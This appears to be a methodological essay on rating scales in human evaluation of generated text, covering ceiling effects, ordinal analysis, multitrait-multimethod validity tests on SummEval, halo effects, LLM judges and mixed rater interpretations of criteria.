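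### When nearly every text gets a 4 or a 5

If most texts are good, raters crowd into the top of the scale and the scores stop telling the texts apart. This is a ceiling effect. The two groups of raters in the study by Xie and colleagues show what it does to agreement. These are the fluency scores for stories of five sentences:

| | Crowd workers | University volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of the systems and human writers | 3.55 to 4.40 | 4.27 to 4.78 |
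| Stories on which all three raters chose the same number | 17.2% | 38.6% |
| Correlation of one rater with the mean of the other two | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The volunteers mostly chose 4 or 5. They gave identical scores more than twice as often as the other group, but their scores rose and fell together less. Three people picking from all five numbers at random would all match 4 per cent of the time (5 × 1/125). If they picked only between 4 and 5 at random, they would match 25 per cent of the time. Much of the volunteers' extra exact matches could therefore come from using fewer numbers. The two groups also read different stories, which may explain some of the difference.

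The correlation falls because reliability, in the classical model, depends on how much the texts' true scores vary. If the true scores have a variance of 0.7 and the errors 0.3, reliability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. If the texts are more alike, so that the true scores have a variance of only 0.1, and raters are just as careful, reliability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25.

The fluency scores for the conversations ChatGPT wrote for *AnnoLLM* are an extreme case, with 297 fives and three fours, for an average of 4.99. The raters were less generous on consistency, where fewer than half of the scores were the top mark of three. With nearly every fluency score at the top of the scale, even a chance-corrected coefficient means little. If the three fours went to three different conversations, Fleiss' kappa would be about −0.01, and if they all went to the same one, it would be 1. *AnnoLLM* describes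 the conversations as remarkably fluent, and by the scale's definition they are, because its upper points depend mostly on the number of grammatical errors and ChatGPT made hardly any.

Ceiling effects in fluency ratings should be more common now. van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, describe neural systems as tending to write fluent text that isn't always factually correct. The fluency ratings in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), probably nearly all fours and fives, are a recent example. From such scores, an evaluator can't tell whether the texts are equally fluent or differ in ways the scale can't capture. Evaluators could stop asking about fluency or raise the top of the scale, for instance by comparing texts with good professional writing.

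### What an average assumes about the steps

Rating scales produce ordinal data, meaning that a 5 is better than a 4 and a 4 is better than a 3, but the two steps are not necessarily the same size. On the scale in *AnnoLLM*, a 3 means many errors, a 4 means several, and a 5 means no errors and extreme fluency. The step from 4 to 5 may well be larger than the step from 3 to 4, but averaging the ratings treats them as equal.

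Suppose two models each write ten texts. Model A gets one 3, eight 4s and one 5. Model B gets one 2, four 3s and five 5s.

| How far a 5 is above a 4 | Average of model A | Average of model B |
|---|---|---|
| One point, as usual | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Two points, so that a 5 counts as 6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The two codings produce different winners from the same ratings, though both keep the five points in the right order. If the other steps are all one point, B beats A when the step between the top two ratings is larger than 1.25 points. The ratings contain no information about whether it is that large.

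Psychologists have the same problem with Likert scales, the usual name for scales of this kind. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as equally spaced measurements. They showed that this can produce differences that don't exist, hide ones that do, and reverse the order of two groups. Kruschke's blog, Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018), illustrates a reversal with viewers' ratings of two films. The metric and ordinal analyses give strong but opposite results, and the ordinal one fits the ratings much better.

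Their alternative, the ordered-probit model, starts from an unobserved continuous quality that follows a bell curve and assumes that raters cut it into categories at certain thresholds τ. For a model whose texts have an average quality μ and a spread σ, the probability of a score k is

P(score = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analysis estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps can have any size.

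In the model, a ceiling can also reverse the order of two averages even when the steps are equal. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. One language model's texts have an average quality of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2, and another's have an average of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratings would average about 4.32 for the first and 4.72 for the second, because the first model's best texts can't earn more than a 5, while its worst texts still get low ratings. It is debatable whether this makes the first model's lower average rating wrong. The hidden quality above a 5 exists only because the analysis assumes a bell curve, and someone who needs dependable texts might prefer the second model anyway.

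Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, applied this argument to text generation. They fitted ordinal models to existing evaluations, including ratings of fluency and naturalness, then simulated new experiments from them in which one system really was better. An ordinal analysis was always more likely to find the difference than one that treated the ratings as interval data. With 50 texts per system, it did about as well as the interval analysis with 100. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favoured the ordinal analysis to some degree, but an evaluator who wants to detect small differences loses little by using it. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on free software for fitting ordinal models.

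*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examines what must be true of raters for an average rating to reflect their preferences. It cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on text generation treated the points of a Likert scale as equally spaced, and only one justified doing so. The paper analyzes ratings using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a person gets from something. It treats a rating as an estimate of one text's utility, and the average as an estimate of the utility a reader can expect from the model.

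Rounding alone can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a rater's real opinion of two texts by model X is 2.6 each, and of two texts by model Y 2.4 and 3.4. Y has the higher average, 2.9 to 2.6. On a scale of whole numbers, X gets two 3s and Y gets a 2 and a 3, so X ranks higher. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding can only cause a reversal if the real gap is under one point. New models are often only slightly better than earlier ones, so this limit often doesn't rule out a reversal.

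Averaging ratings also assumes that readers care about the average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a company that can't use a chatbot if it ever produces offensive text. If two models never do, the company may prefer the one that writes better, but it will reject any model that does, however well it writes. Similarly for fluency, a publisher might choose a model that never writes gibberish over one that sometimes does but whose good pages are better.

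To test the usual rating method, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowd workers each read stories for five prompts, written by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people. The workers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated how likely it was that one writer was better than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model to tie. The estimates confirmed all five expectations, but the ratings confirmed only two.

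This is weaker evidence against averages than it sounds. The ratings put all four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, though two expected differences, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not statistically significant. The other unexpected result was that human-written stories scored 0.39 points below the largest model's, a gap that was significant only at the 10 per cent level. A tie was expected because readers in earlier research couldn't tell the two apart, but readers who can't tell who wrote a story may still like one better. The experiment shows that ratings are imprecise, but it doesn't show them reversing an independently established preference.

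### When the average is good enough

The usual reply is that means and t-tests work well in practice, and some methodologists have defended using them on Likert data for that reason. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check when comparing averages makes sense. It makes sense if one set of ratings stochastically dominates the other, meaning that at every point on the scale, its share of ratings at or above that point is at least as large.

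An average can be written as the value of the lowest point plus, for each step, the size of the step times the share of texts that reached it or went higher:

average = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁)·P(score ≥ 2) + (c₃ − c₂)·P(score ≥ 3) + …

If model A has at least as large a share of texts as model B at or above every point on the scale, its average can't be lower, however far apart the points are. In the example above, 90 per cent of A's texts scored 4 or more, against 50 per cent of B's, but 10 per cent of A's scored 5, against 50 per cent of B's. Which model has the higher average therefore depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. Schnuerch and colleagues stress that a non-parametric test, which uses only the order of the scores, doesn't solve this problem, because it also reduces each set of ratings to its central tendency.

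The check needs only the number of ratings at each point, which papers could print next to the average. Dominance is likely when one model is plainly better, but unlikely when a steady model is compared with an erratic one. It also does not rule out distortion from differences between raters or from a scale that tops out. The results of Xie and colleagues fit the optimistic view. Crowd workers and volunteers differed in strictness and read different stories, but both groups rated GPT-3 well above the older systems on every quality, often by half a point or more. None of these defences applies to a gap as small as the hundredth of a point in the RETRO study.

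### Sliders and magnitude estimation

A slider from 0 to 100 gets rid of most of the rounding. The annual WMT competition for machine translation has used one since 2017, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales over five-point ones. But excellent texts can still pile up at the top of a slider, and the distance from 90 to 95 doesn't necessarily mean the same as the distance from 40 to 45. Raters may also use different parts of the slider. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe one rater who stays between 0 and 10 and another who stays between 90 and 100. If both score every model, the difference between them cancels out when the models are compared, but a third rater who uses the whole slider would outweigh them both.

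They report a proof that scores from different people can be combined if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outcomes and gives them the same values. Evaluators of translations can come close to meeting this condition by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation. They consider it impossible to meet for open-ended writing, because a story has no single best version.

Magnitude estimation uses a scale with no fixed ends. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the classic version, in which raters choose their own scale and compare each item with one reference item. In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) gave the reference text a set number. If that number is 100, a text that seems twice as good gets 200 and one that seems half as good gets 50. An open-ended scale suits fluency in one respect, because fluency has no obvious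 maximum. The RankME method also asks raters to rank the competing texts against one another.

Novikova and colleagues compared the methods on short restaurant descriptions that three systems had written from lists of facts. Three crowd workers judged each of 100 texts per system. The workers judged naturalness, which Novikova and colleagues equate with fluency, by whether a native speaker could have produced the text, and informativeness by whether the text gave all the useful information in the list. The figures below are intra-class correlations from the version of the experiment in which workers judged one quality at a time. These correlations are near 1 when raters give the same text similar scores.

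| Method | Naturalness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| RankME | 0.42 | 0.82 |

RankME clearly helped with naturalness ratings, and *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the organisers of a competition with 20 systems adopted it. But no method clearly ranked the three systems on naturalness. Even with a reference text, raters have to decide what "twice as natural" means, and a rater who thinks of grammar will get a different ratio from one who thinks of style.

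Changing the method raised agreement on naturalness by 0.30 and on informativeness by only 0.04, because even the plain six-point scale worked well for informativeness. Raters can check whether a description leaves something out by going through the list of facts.

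## Whether raters can tell fluency, coherence and other qualities apart

Evaluations often report separate scores for several qualities, such as 4.1 for fluency and 3.9 for coherence. The second score adds information only if raters judged the two qualities separately. They may instead have formed one overall impression of each text and entered it twice, which a better scale would not reveal. Psychologists had the same problem with ratings of people, and two of them published a test for it in 1959.

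### The multitrait-multimethod test

A score depends on both the quality being rated and how it is measured, including the scale and the rater. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore call every test a "trait-method unit". To separate the two influences, researchers must measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate all the correlations between the scores. When people rate texts, the traits are criteria such as fluency and coherence, and each rater can count as a method.

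Suppose Ann and Ben score the same texts for fluency and coherence. The table then contains four kinds of correlation, shown here with invented values:

| | Same rater | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality | Ann's fluency scores and her fluency scores a month later: 0.90 | Ann's fluency and Ben's fluency: 0.70 |
| Different qualities | Ann's fluency and Ann's coherence: 0.45 | Ann's fluency and Ben's coherence: 0.30 |

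Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Ann's fluency scores should correlate well above zero with Ben's. This is evidence of convergent validity. If the correlation is near zero, neither rater may be measuring fluency, or only one of them may be, or fluency may not be a single property.
2. Ann's fluency scores should correlate more with Ben's fluency scores than with Ben's coherence scores. Campbell and Fiske thought this almost too obvious to state, but found that published data often failed it. A failure means that the word on the form makes little difference to what raters do.
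3. Ann's fluency scores should correlate more with Ben's fluency scores than with Ann's own coherence scores. If they don't, the scores depend more on who is rating than on what they are rating.
4. The qualities should relate to one another in the same way whoever rates them. If fluency goes with coherence in Ann's scores and with relevance in Ben's, the two probably read the criteria differently.

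Requirements 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. The bottom row of the table also shows roughly how much the rater adds to a correlation. Both correlations in that row are between fluency and coherence, but the one within Ann's own scores is 0.15 higher. If all the scores are about equally reliable, that difference comes from Ann.

Most of Campbell and Fiske's examples showed weak validity. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. The children's ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated with the test for that trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

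Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Three raters with the same form and instructions are fairly similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than agreement between a rating and, say, a count of contradictions. The test can also show only that coherence differs from the qualities researchers put in the table. It is still widely used in psychology, and Marsh et al. have recently extended it.

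### Seventeen systems, three experts, four criteria

Xiao and colleagues applied the test to SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries of news articles that Fabbri and colleagues published in 2021. Seventeen systems wrote 100 summaries each. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance (whether it covers the article's main points) and consistency (whether it agrees with the article).

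Xiao and colleagues analyzed scores by system rather than by summary. For each combination of expert and criterion, they averaged the scores for each system, which gave a list of 17 averages. They then correlated these lists using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, so if there are no ties, a tau of 0.53 means that two lists agree on the order of about 104 pairs and disagree on about 32.

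The table below summarises the results. Each correlation between two experts on the same criterion is compared with six others, each of which correlates one expert's scores for that criterion with the other expert's scores for a different criterion. With three pairs of experts, that makes 18 comparisons per criterion.

| Criterion | Correlation between experts on this criterion | Comparison values that are higher |
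|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 to 0.81 | 1 of 18 |
| Consistency | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0 of 18 |
| Relevance | 0.72 to 0.79 | 0 of 18 |
| Fluency | 0.40 to 0.63 | 7 of 18 |

Xiao and colleagues report that an expert's coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlations between different experts' scores for the same criterion. Expert 1's coherence scores agree slightly better with Expert 3's relevance scores (0.72) than with Expert 3's coherence scores (0.69). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic under two names.

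Fluency looks worse by the second requirement. Expert 1's fluency scores correlate at 0.53 with Expert 2's fluency scores and at 0.74 with Expert 2's relevance scores. Expert 1's fluency scores therefore predict how Expert 2 ranked the systems for relevance almost as well as Expert 1's relevance scores do (a correlation of 0.79).

The rap and Hindi studies found more agreement on fluency than on coherence, but SummEval found the opposite. *Coherent Comment Generation for Chinese Articles with a Graph-to-Sequence Model* (2019), a small study in which three raters scored machine-written comments on news stories, also found less agreement on fluency than on the other criteria. The raters' scores correlated at around 0.6.

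One reason may be a ceiling effect. Calculations from the factor analysis described below show that each expert gave the top mark for fluency to between 79 and 86 per cent of the summaries, and for coherence to between 9 and 38 per cent. Campbell and Fiske warn that comparisons between traits are distorted when some vary much less than others within the sample. But the experts gave the top mark for consistency even more often, to 86 to 89 per cent of the summaries, and still agreed on it, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

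Correlations over 17 systems are also imprecise. By a common approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a tau of 0.53 runs from about 0.23 to 0.74, and for a tau of 0.74 from about 0.53 to 0.86. The difference between the two taus corresponds to about 14 of the 136 pairs of systems. The table also contains 66 correlations between different sets of scores, so some will look unusual by chance. I would therefore not put much weight on the 0.74 alone. The overlap between coherence and relevance is better supported, since it appears in the scores of all three experts.

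### The same ratings, summary by summary

Xiao and colleagues followed up with a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a small number of hidden variables can account for the correlations among many scores. They assumed four hidden factors, one per criterion, and let each expert's scores depend only on the factor they were supposed to measure:

x = λf + u

Here x is the quality the expert perceives, f is the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the score depends on the factor, and u is everything else. Because the scores cluster near the top of the scale, the model treats them as ordered categories separated by thresholds, as an ordered-probit model does.

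The four-factor model fits well. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, is 0.047, and researchers usually regard values below 0.05 as good. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for four separate factors. But the estimated correlation between the coherence and relevance factors is 0.86, so each accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the other. The other factor correlations range from 0.51 to 0.68. Xiao and colleagues do not report whether a simpler model that merges coherence and relevance would fit about as well.

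The model also gives another view of fluency, because it works with ratings of single summaries and not with averages for systems. It implies that two experts' scores for the same criterion correlate at the product of their loadings. For fluency, Experts 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.98 and 0.88:

0.98 × 0.88 ≈ 0.86

For different criteria, one also multiplies by the correlation between the two factors. Expert 1's fluency and Expert 2's relevance should therefore correlate at

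0.98 × 0.85 × 0.53 ≈ 0.44

These figures can't be compared in size with Kendall's tau, but their order has reversed. For single summaries, Expert 1's fluency scores correlate much more strongly with Expert 2's fluency scores than with Expert 2's relevance scores. The experts apparently agree on which summaries are disfluent but still rank the 17 systems differently. That could happen if most systems are nearly tied on fluency, so that a few summaries decide their order. It would also explain why each expert's averages look very stable across articles (coefficients of 0.95 to 0.97), since one or two very bad systems are enough to produce high values.

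Both levels support the same conclusion about coherence and relevance. The model-implied correlation is 0.79 between Expert 1's and Expert 2's coherence scores, and 0.66 between Expert 1's coherence scores and Expert 2's relevance scores.

Xiao and colleagues recommend reconsidering whether the criteria are distinct, reviewing the instructions, and checking whether the test texts differ enough for the ratings to show the distinction.

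### An LLM judge that separates the criteria less well

Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on G-Eval, a 2023 method in which a language model reasons through evaluation steps for a criterion and then gives a score. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and combined the three experts' scores into one per criterion.

The experts' combined scores for different criteria correlate at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4's scores and 0.73 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's coherence and relevance scores correlate at 0.90, so they contain largely the same information.

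GPT-4 does reasonably well on relevance and consistency. Its scores for each of these correlate most with the experts' scores for the same criterion. On coherence and fluency it fails:

| GPT-4's score for | Experts' coherence | Experts' consistency | Experts' fluency | Experts' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GPT-4's coherence scores predict the experts' fluency scores better than GPT-4's fluency scores do. Scores can also depend heavily on which model gives them. GPT-3.5's fluency scores correlate at 0.87 with its own coherence scores but at only 0.51 with GPT-4's fluency scores.

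### The halo effect

Psychologists call it a halo effect when one person's scores for different qualities correlate too closely. The term comes from Edward Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Thorndike concluded that raters think of a person as generally rather good or rather inferior, and that this feeling influences their judgement of each quality. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook on choosing workers, reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 between one judge's ratings of different qualities in 137 aviation cadets. Thorndike also found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices.

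Thorndike appealed to common sense in calling such numbers unreasonably high. Campbell and Fiske wanted better evidence, and they discuss a 1956 study by Mayo that came closer to providing it. Peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, and Mayo also had objective measures of both. The peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, but the objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Rated intelligence correlated as strongly with measured effort as with measured intelligence (0.46 for each), apparently because people who worked hard seemed clever to their peers.

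With texts, the same thing could happen if a rater notices bad grammar in the opening sentence, decides the text is poor, and marks down its coherence too. A charming opening could lead the rater to score coherence too high.

In SummEval, an expert's scores for two criteria correlate about as strongly as one expert's scores for the first criterion and another expert's for the second. If each expert had a halo of their own, the scores from a single expert should correlate more. Averaged over all pairs of criteria, the correlation is 0.47 within the same expert and 0.49 between different experts. For coherence and relevance alone, it is 0.67 within experts and 0.65 between them.

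The overlap between coherence and relevance in SummEval doesn't seem to come from individual experts' quirks. Averages over 100 summaries might hide halos that affect single summaries, because an expert who is too generous with one may be too harsh with the next. But the factor analysis used single summaries, and if such halos were large, a model without a separate factor for each expert should have fitted badly.

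Comparing the three experts cannot detect influences they all share. For instance, they might all be impressed by summaries that copy whole sentences from the article and rate them higher on every criterion. This shared halo would show up as agreement between the experts. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where they could not interpret the general factor until someone added methods and traits that differed more.

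### Fluency and adequacy in machine translation

In 2007, machine translation researchers began to doubt that their scales for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning a translation keeps) measured separate qualities. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce et al., 2007) reports on an annual competition in which more than 100 people spent 330 hours judging translations between English and four other languages. For part of the work, the judges scored fluency and adequacy on the Linguistic Data Consortium's five-point scales.

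Researchers had developed separate scales for fluency and adequacy because a clumsy translation may still contain all the information. Callison-Burch and colleagues write that people seem to "have a hard time separating these two aspects", and that the distinction might be false. Their evidence is the correlation between the systems' average scores on the two scales. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 1.00 in the six comparisons of translations into English, and between 0.71 and 0.96 in the six comparisons out of English that they list.

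Each of these comparisons involved only five to eight systems. For German news translated into English, the correlation of 0.90 means that the five systems ranked in the same order on both scales, except that the second and third were swapped. Systran's system was first on both scales and Saarland University's was last. The similar rankings may reflect a halo effect, but they may also be accurate.

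The judges didn't agree closely on either scale. Two judges gave the same translation the same fluency score 40 per cent of the time and the same adequacy score 38 per cent of the time. Callison-Burch and colleagues set chance agreement at 20 per cent, which gives kappas of 0.250 and 0.226. Judges were more consistent with themselves when they scored the same translation twice, with kappas of 0.537 for fluency and 0.468 for adequacy. The gap between the kappa of 0.25 for fluency and the rank correlation of 0.9 between fluency and adequacy is weak evidence that the second requirement fails, because kappa counts exact matches on single sentences and the rank correlations use averages over many sentences.

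The instructions did not specify how many grammatical errors, or what sort, separate one level of fluency from the next. Callison-Burch and colleagues observed that many judges made up their own rules, and recommended asking judges to rank translations instead, which was quicker and produced more agreement (a kappa of 0.373 for whole sentences). Ranking does not show whether people can separate fluency from adequacy, because judges no longer have to. Machine translation evaluation later moved to other protocols.

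### Correlations above 0.9 elsewhere

Similar results appear outside translation. Belz and colleagues cite several studies of text generation from 2009 to 2020 that report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between criteria that seem very different, such as readability and similarity of meaning. Some of these studies had raters assess each criterion separately to keep them from mixing the two up, and the correlations were just as high.

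They also cite a counterexample from 2006, in which Belz and Reiter had people judge computer-written weather forecasts for fluency and accuracy, and compared the judgements with automatic metrics. Every metric correlated highly with fluency, but none correlated with accuracy. This could not have happened if the fluency and accuracy scores had been nearly identical, so raters do judge the two differently for some texts. A forecast can easily be fluent and wrong, since the accuracy of a wind speed doesn't depend on the sentence around it.

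### What readers group together when nobody names the criteria

Researchers who put "coherence" and "relevance" on a rating form assume that readers perceive them as separate qualities. Another approach is to have readers rate texts on many adjectives and see which ratings go together. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) describe such a study, first published in 2025, in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*. Native German speakers rated machine-translated texts (350 participants) or machine-written summaries (425) on about 20 sliders from 0 to 6, each between a pair of opposites such as "simple" and "complicated". The researchers told them to judge the language and disregard the content as far as possible, and did not mention that machines had written the texts.

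This time the factor analysis was exploratory, so the data determined which adjectives belonged together. Pham and colleagues dropped pairs that fitted no factor well or fitted several, and ended up with eight pairs in four groups for each kind of text:

| Factor | Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | precise, complete, unambiguous, clear (53.2% of variance) | precise, complete, coherent, logical (54.4%) |
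| 2 | simple, direct (8.4%) | simple, straightforward (14.3%) |
| 3 | grammatical (10.5%) | unambiguous (10.6%) |
| 4 | neat (8.0%) | predictable (2.6%) |

A single factor accounts for more than half of the variance in both the summaries and the translations. In the summaries, this factor includes "coherent", "precise", "complete" and "logical". Readers who found a summary coherent also tended to find it complete, although completeness is a judgement about content that coherence is not supposed to include. Coherence was similarly correlated with relevance in SummEval. In the translations, grammaticality formed a separate factor, so readers could judge whether a sentence was grammatical independently of whether it was precise.

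The number of factors is uncertain. Pham and colleagues obtained a clean structure partly by removing the adjectives that blurred it. Several factors depend on a single pair, and a model with four factors for eight pairs can hardly fit badly, because its test of fit has only two degrees of freedom. The groups also depend on the adjectives offered, which the researchers chose to match the errors they had found in the texts.

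The large first factor, like the correlations in translation, could reflect either a halo effect or real differences in quality. Each participant rated one text on every pair before seeing the next, conditions that strongly favor a halo effect. But the researchers had deliberately picked texts of widely varying quality, so some really were bad in every way.

### Better systems may be better at everything

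High correlations between criteria don't prove that raters confuse them. Changes that make a system better, such as more training data or a larger model, are likely to improve both its grammar and its choice of content. In the study by Xie and colleagues, GPT-3 was ahead of older story-writing systems on every quality, and few people would attribute that to a halo. Psychologists recognised early that a halo may be partly accurate, as the title of Bingham's *Halo, Invalid and Valid* (1939) suggests.

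This defence is strong, and it applies to nearly all the evidence above, because most of the correlations are between averages for systems. Averaging makes it worse. Suppose raters separate fluency and coherence perfectly, and within any one system, a text's fluency has nothing to do with its coherence. Let the systems' true averages have a variance of 0.1 on each criterion, with a covariance of 0.09 because good systems are good at both. Let the variance from text to text within a system be 0.9. For single texts, the correlation between the two criteria is

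0.09 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.09

For averages over 100 texts per system, the variation from text to text shrinks by a factor of 100, and the correlation is

0.09 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 0.83

The raters in this example make no mistakes, but their averages would look as if they had confused the two criteria.

However, if two criteria always put systems in the same order, reporting both adds nothing to a comparison of systems, even when raters can tell the criteria apart. Presenting fluency and coherence scores as separate achievements would then count one achievement twice.

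Three kinds of study could help to decide whether raters confuse the criteria or the systems really do improve on all of them.

Researchers can remove the differences between systems by computing the correlation between fluency and coherence among texts from the same system. A correlation near zero means that raters are separating the criteria. A high correlation is inconclusive, because a difficult subject could harm both the grammar and the structure of a text. Researchers can then compare the correlation within one rater's scores to the correlation between different raters' scores to see how much comes from individual raters' halo effects. SummEval has enough data for this, with 1,700 summaries and three ratings per criterion.

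**Altering texts in one respect only.** An article about a damaged bridge might lead to this summary:

> Engineers found cracks in the old bridge in March. The council closed it a week later. Repairs will take until spring.

Researchers could make three worse versions of it and give each rater only one:

| Version | Score that should fall | Scores that should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| "The council closed it a week later. Repairs will take until spring. Engineers found cracks in the old bridge in March." | Coherence | Fluency, relevance |
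| "Engineer find crack in old bridge in March. Council close it week later. Repair will take until spring." | Fluency | Coherence, relevance |
| "A choir sang on the old bridge in March. The mayor joined in a week later. A second concert will follow in spring." | Relevance | Coherence, fluency |

If raters lower all three scores for every version, they are scoring a general impression. The scores can't be moving together because systems get better at everything, since only one property has changed in each version. In practice, though, it is hard to alter one property alone. For example, some raters will think that a summary beginning with "The council closed it" is badly written as well as badly ordered. The alterations are also cruder than the faults of recent models, so raters who pass this test may still confuse the criteria when differences are subtle. Researchers have also tested LLM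 judges with similar alterations.

A rater who scores only one criterion can't copy the score from another. Wang and colleagues used different raters for each criterion in the RETRO study, but its results can't show whether this worked. The study compared only two models, and with two models the average scores on any two criteria correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively, unless the models tie on one of them. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) used separate surveys for fluency and adequacy and told raters in the adequacy survey, "This is not a question of fluency."

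Using separate raters for each quality prevents only one kind of confusion, however. Someone who rates only coherence may still mark a text down for its grammar, even without seeing a question about fluency. The studies cited by Belz and colleagues, in which correlations stayed above 0.9 after separate assessment, are therefore compatible with both explanations. Giving the altered summaries to separate groups of raters would distinguish between them, because if coherence scores fell when only the grammar had changed, the fluency question could not have caused the drop.

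## How an average hides disagreement about what is being measured

Most evaluations report one mean rating per system for each criterion. If all the raters understood the criterion the same way, the mean estimates how they judged the texts. But if some took "coherent" to mean that the sentences connect and others took it to mean that the text stays on topic, the mean combines answers to two questions in unknown proportions.

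### The arithmetic of a mixed panel

Suppose a share p₁ of raters holds one reading of coherence, a share p₂ holds another, and so on. Let m_sk be the score that system s would get if every rater held reading k. As the number of ratings grows, the mean score of system s tends to

M_s = p₁·m_s1 + p₂·m_s2 + …

The formula assumes that raters with different readings score the same texts. It also covers raters who combine two readings, in which case p₁ is the average weight they give to reading 1.

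Some raters may take "coherent" to mean that each sentence follows from the last, while others take it to mean that the text stays on one topic. Suppose System A writes passages in which each sentence follows from the one before but the text wanders off topic, while System B stays on topic but connects its sentences only moderately well.

| | Score from link readers | Score from topic readers | Mean with shares of 50 and 50 per cent | Mean with shares of 40 and 60 per cent |
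|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| System B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With equal shares A wins by 0.1, and with 40 per cent link readers B wins by 0.1. If p is the share of link readers, A's lead is

1.1·p − 0.9·(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9

which is zero at p = 0.45. Nothing about the texts changes when the order flips.

Half the raters score A more than a point above B, and the other half score B almost a point above A, yet the published means of 3.5 and 3.4 are nearly tied. A reader can't tell from the means that the systems have opposite strengths, or that the winner depends on which raters signed up.

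The order can flip only if a different system leads under each reading. If A led under both, it would lead for any mix of raters, and the mix would affect only the size of the gap. Mixed readings are most harmful when two systems are about equally good overall but have different weaknesses.

With a small panel, the result also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose exactly half of all potential raters are link readers, and raters never make random errors. In a panel of ten, B wins whenever four or fewer are link readers, which happens in 38 per cent of panels. B wins half the time with three raters, a common number, and still wins about 14 per cent of the time with 100.

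### Why more raters and better reliability don't help

Researchers can make sampling error very small by hiring more raters. Suppose 5,000 raters each score one text from each system, with a random error of about one point per score. The gap between A and B then has a standard error of about 0.02, so A's lead of 0.1 is highly significant. A second team that recruits on a site where 40 per cent are link readers finds B ahead by 0.1, which is also highly significant. The results differ because each team has precisely estimated the gap for its own mixture of raters.

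Reliability rises with the number of raters in the same way. In the classical model, averaging n raters leaves the variance of the true scores alone and divides the error variance by n. If a single rater has reliability r, the mean of n raters therefore has reliability

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Averaging ten raters raises a poor single-rater reliability of 0.3 to 3 / 3.7 ≈ 0.81. Coherence ratings can start even lower. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, the first day's crowd workers had an alpha of 0.14 on human-written stories. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, averaging twenty such raters per text, the number in the RETRO study, would give a reliability above 0.75.

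The formula works for any quality, including one that no single rater has in mind. Two imaginary pools of raters illustrate this. In the first, everyone is a link reader but rather careless, so any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3. In the second, half are link readers and half are topic readers, and they are more careful. Scores from two raters with the same reading correlate at 0.6, while scores from two raters with different readings correlate at 0, because the quality of the links in these texts is unrelated to the steadiness of the topic. The average correlation in the second pool is therefore also 0.3.

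| | One reading, careless raters | Two unrelated readings, careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reliability of the mean of ten randomly chosen raters | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Correlation of a very large panel's mean with how well the sentences connect | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between pairs of raters | All about 0.3 | About half at 0.6, half near 0 |
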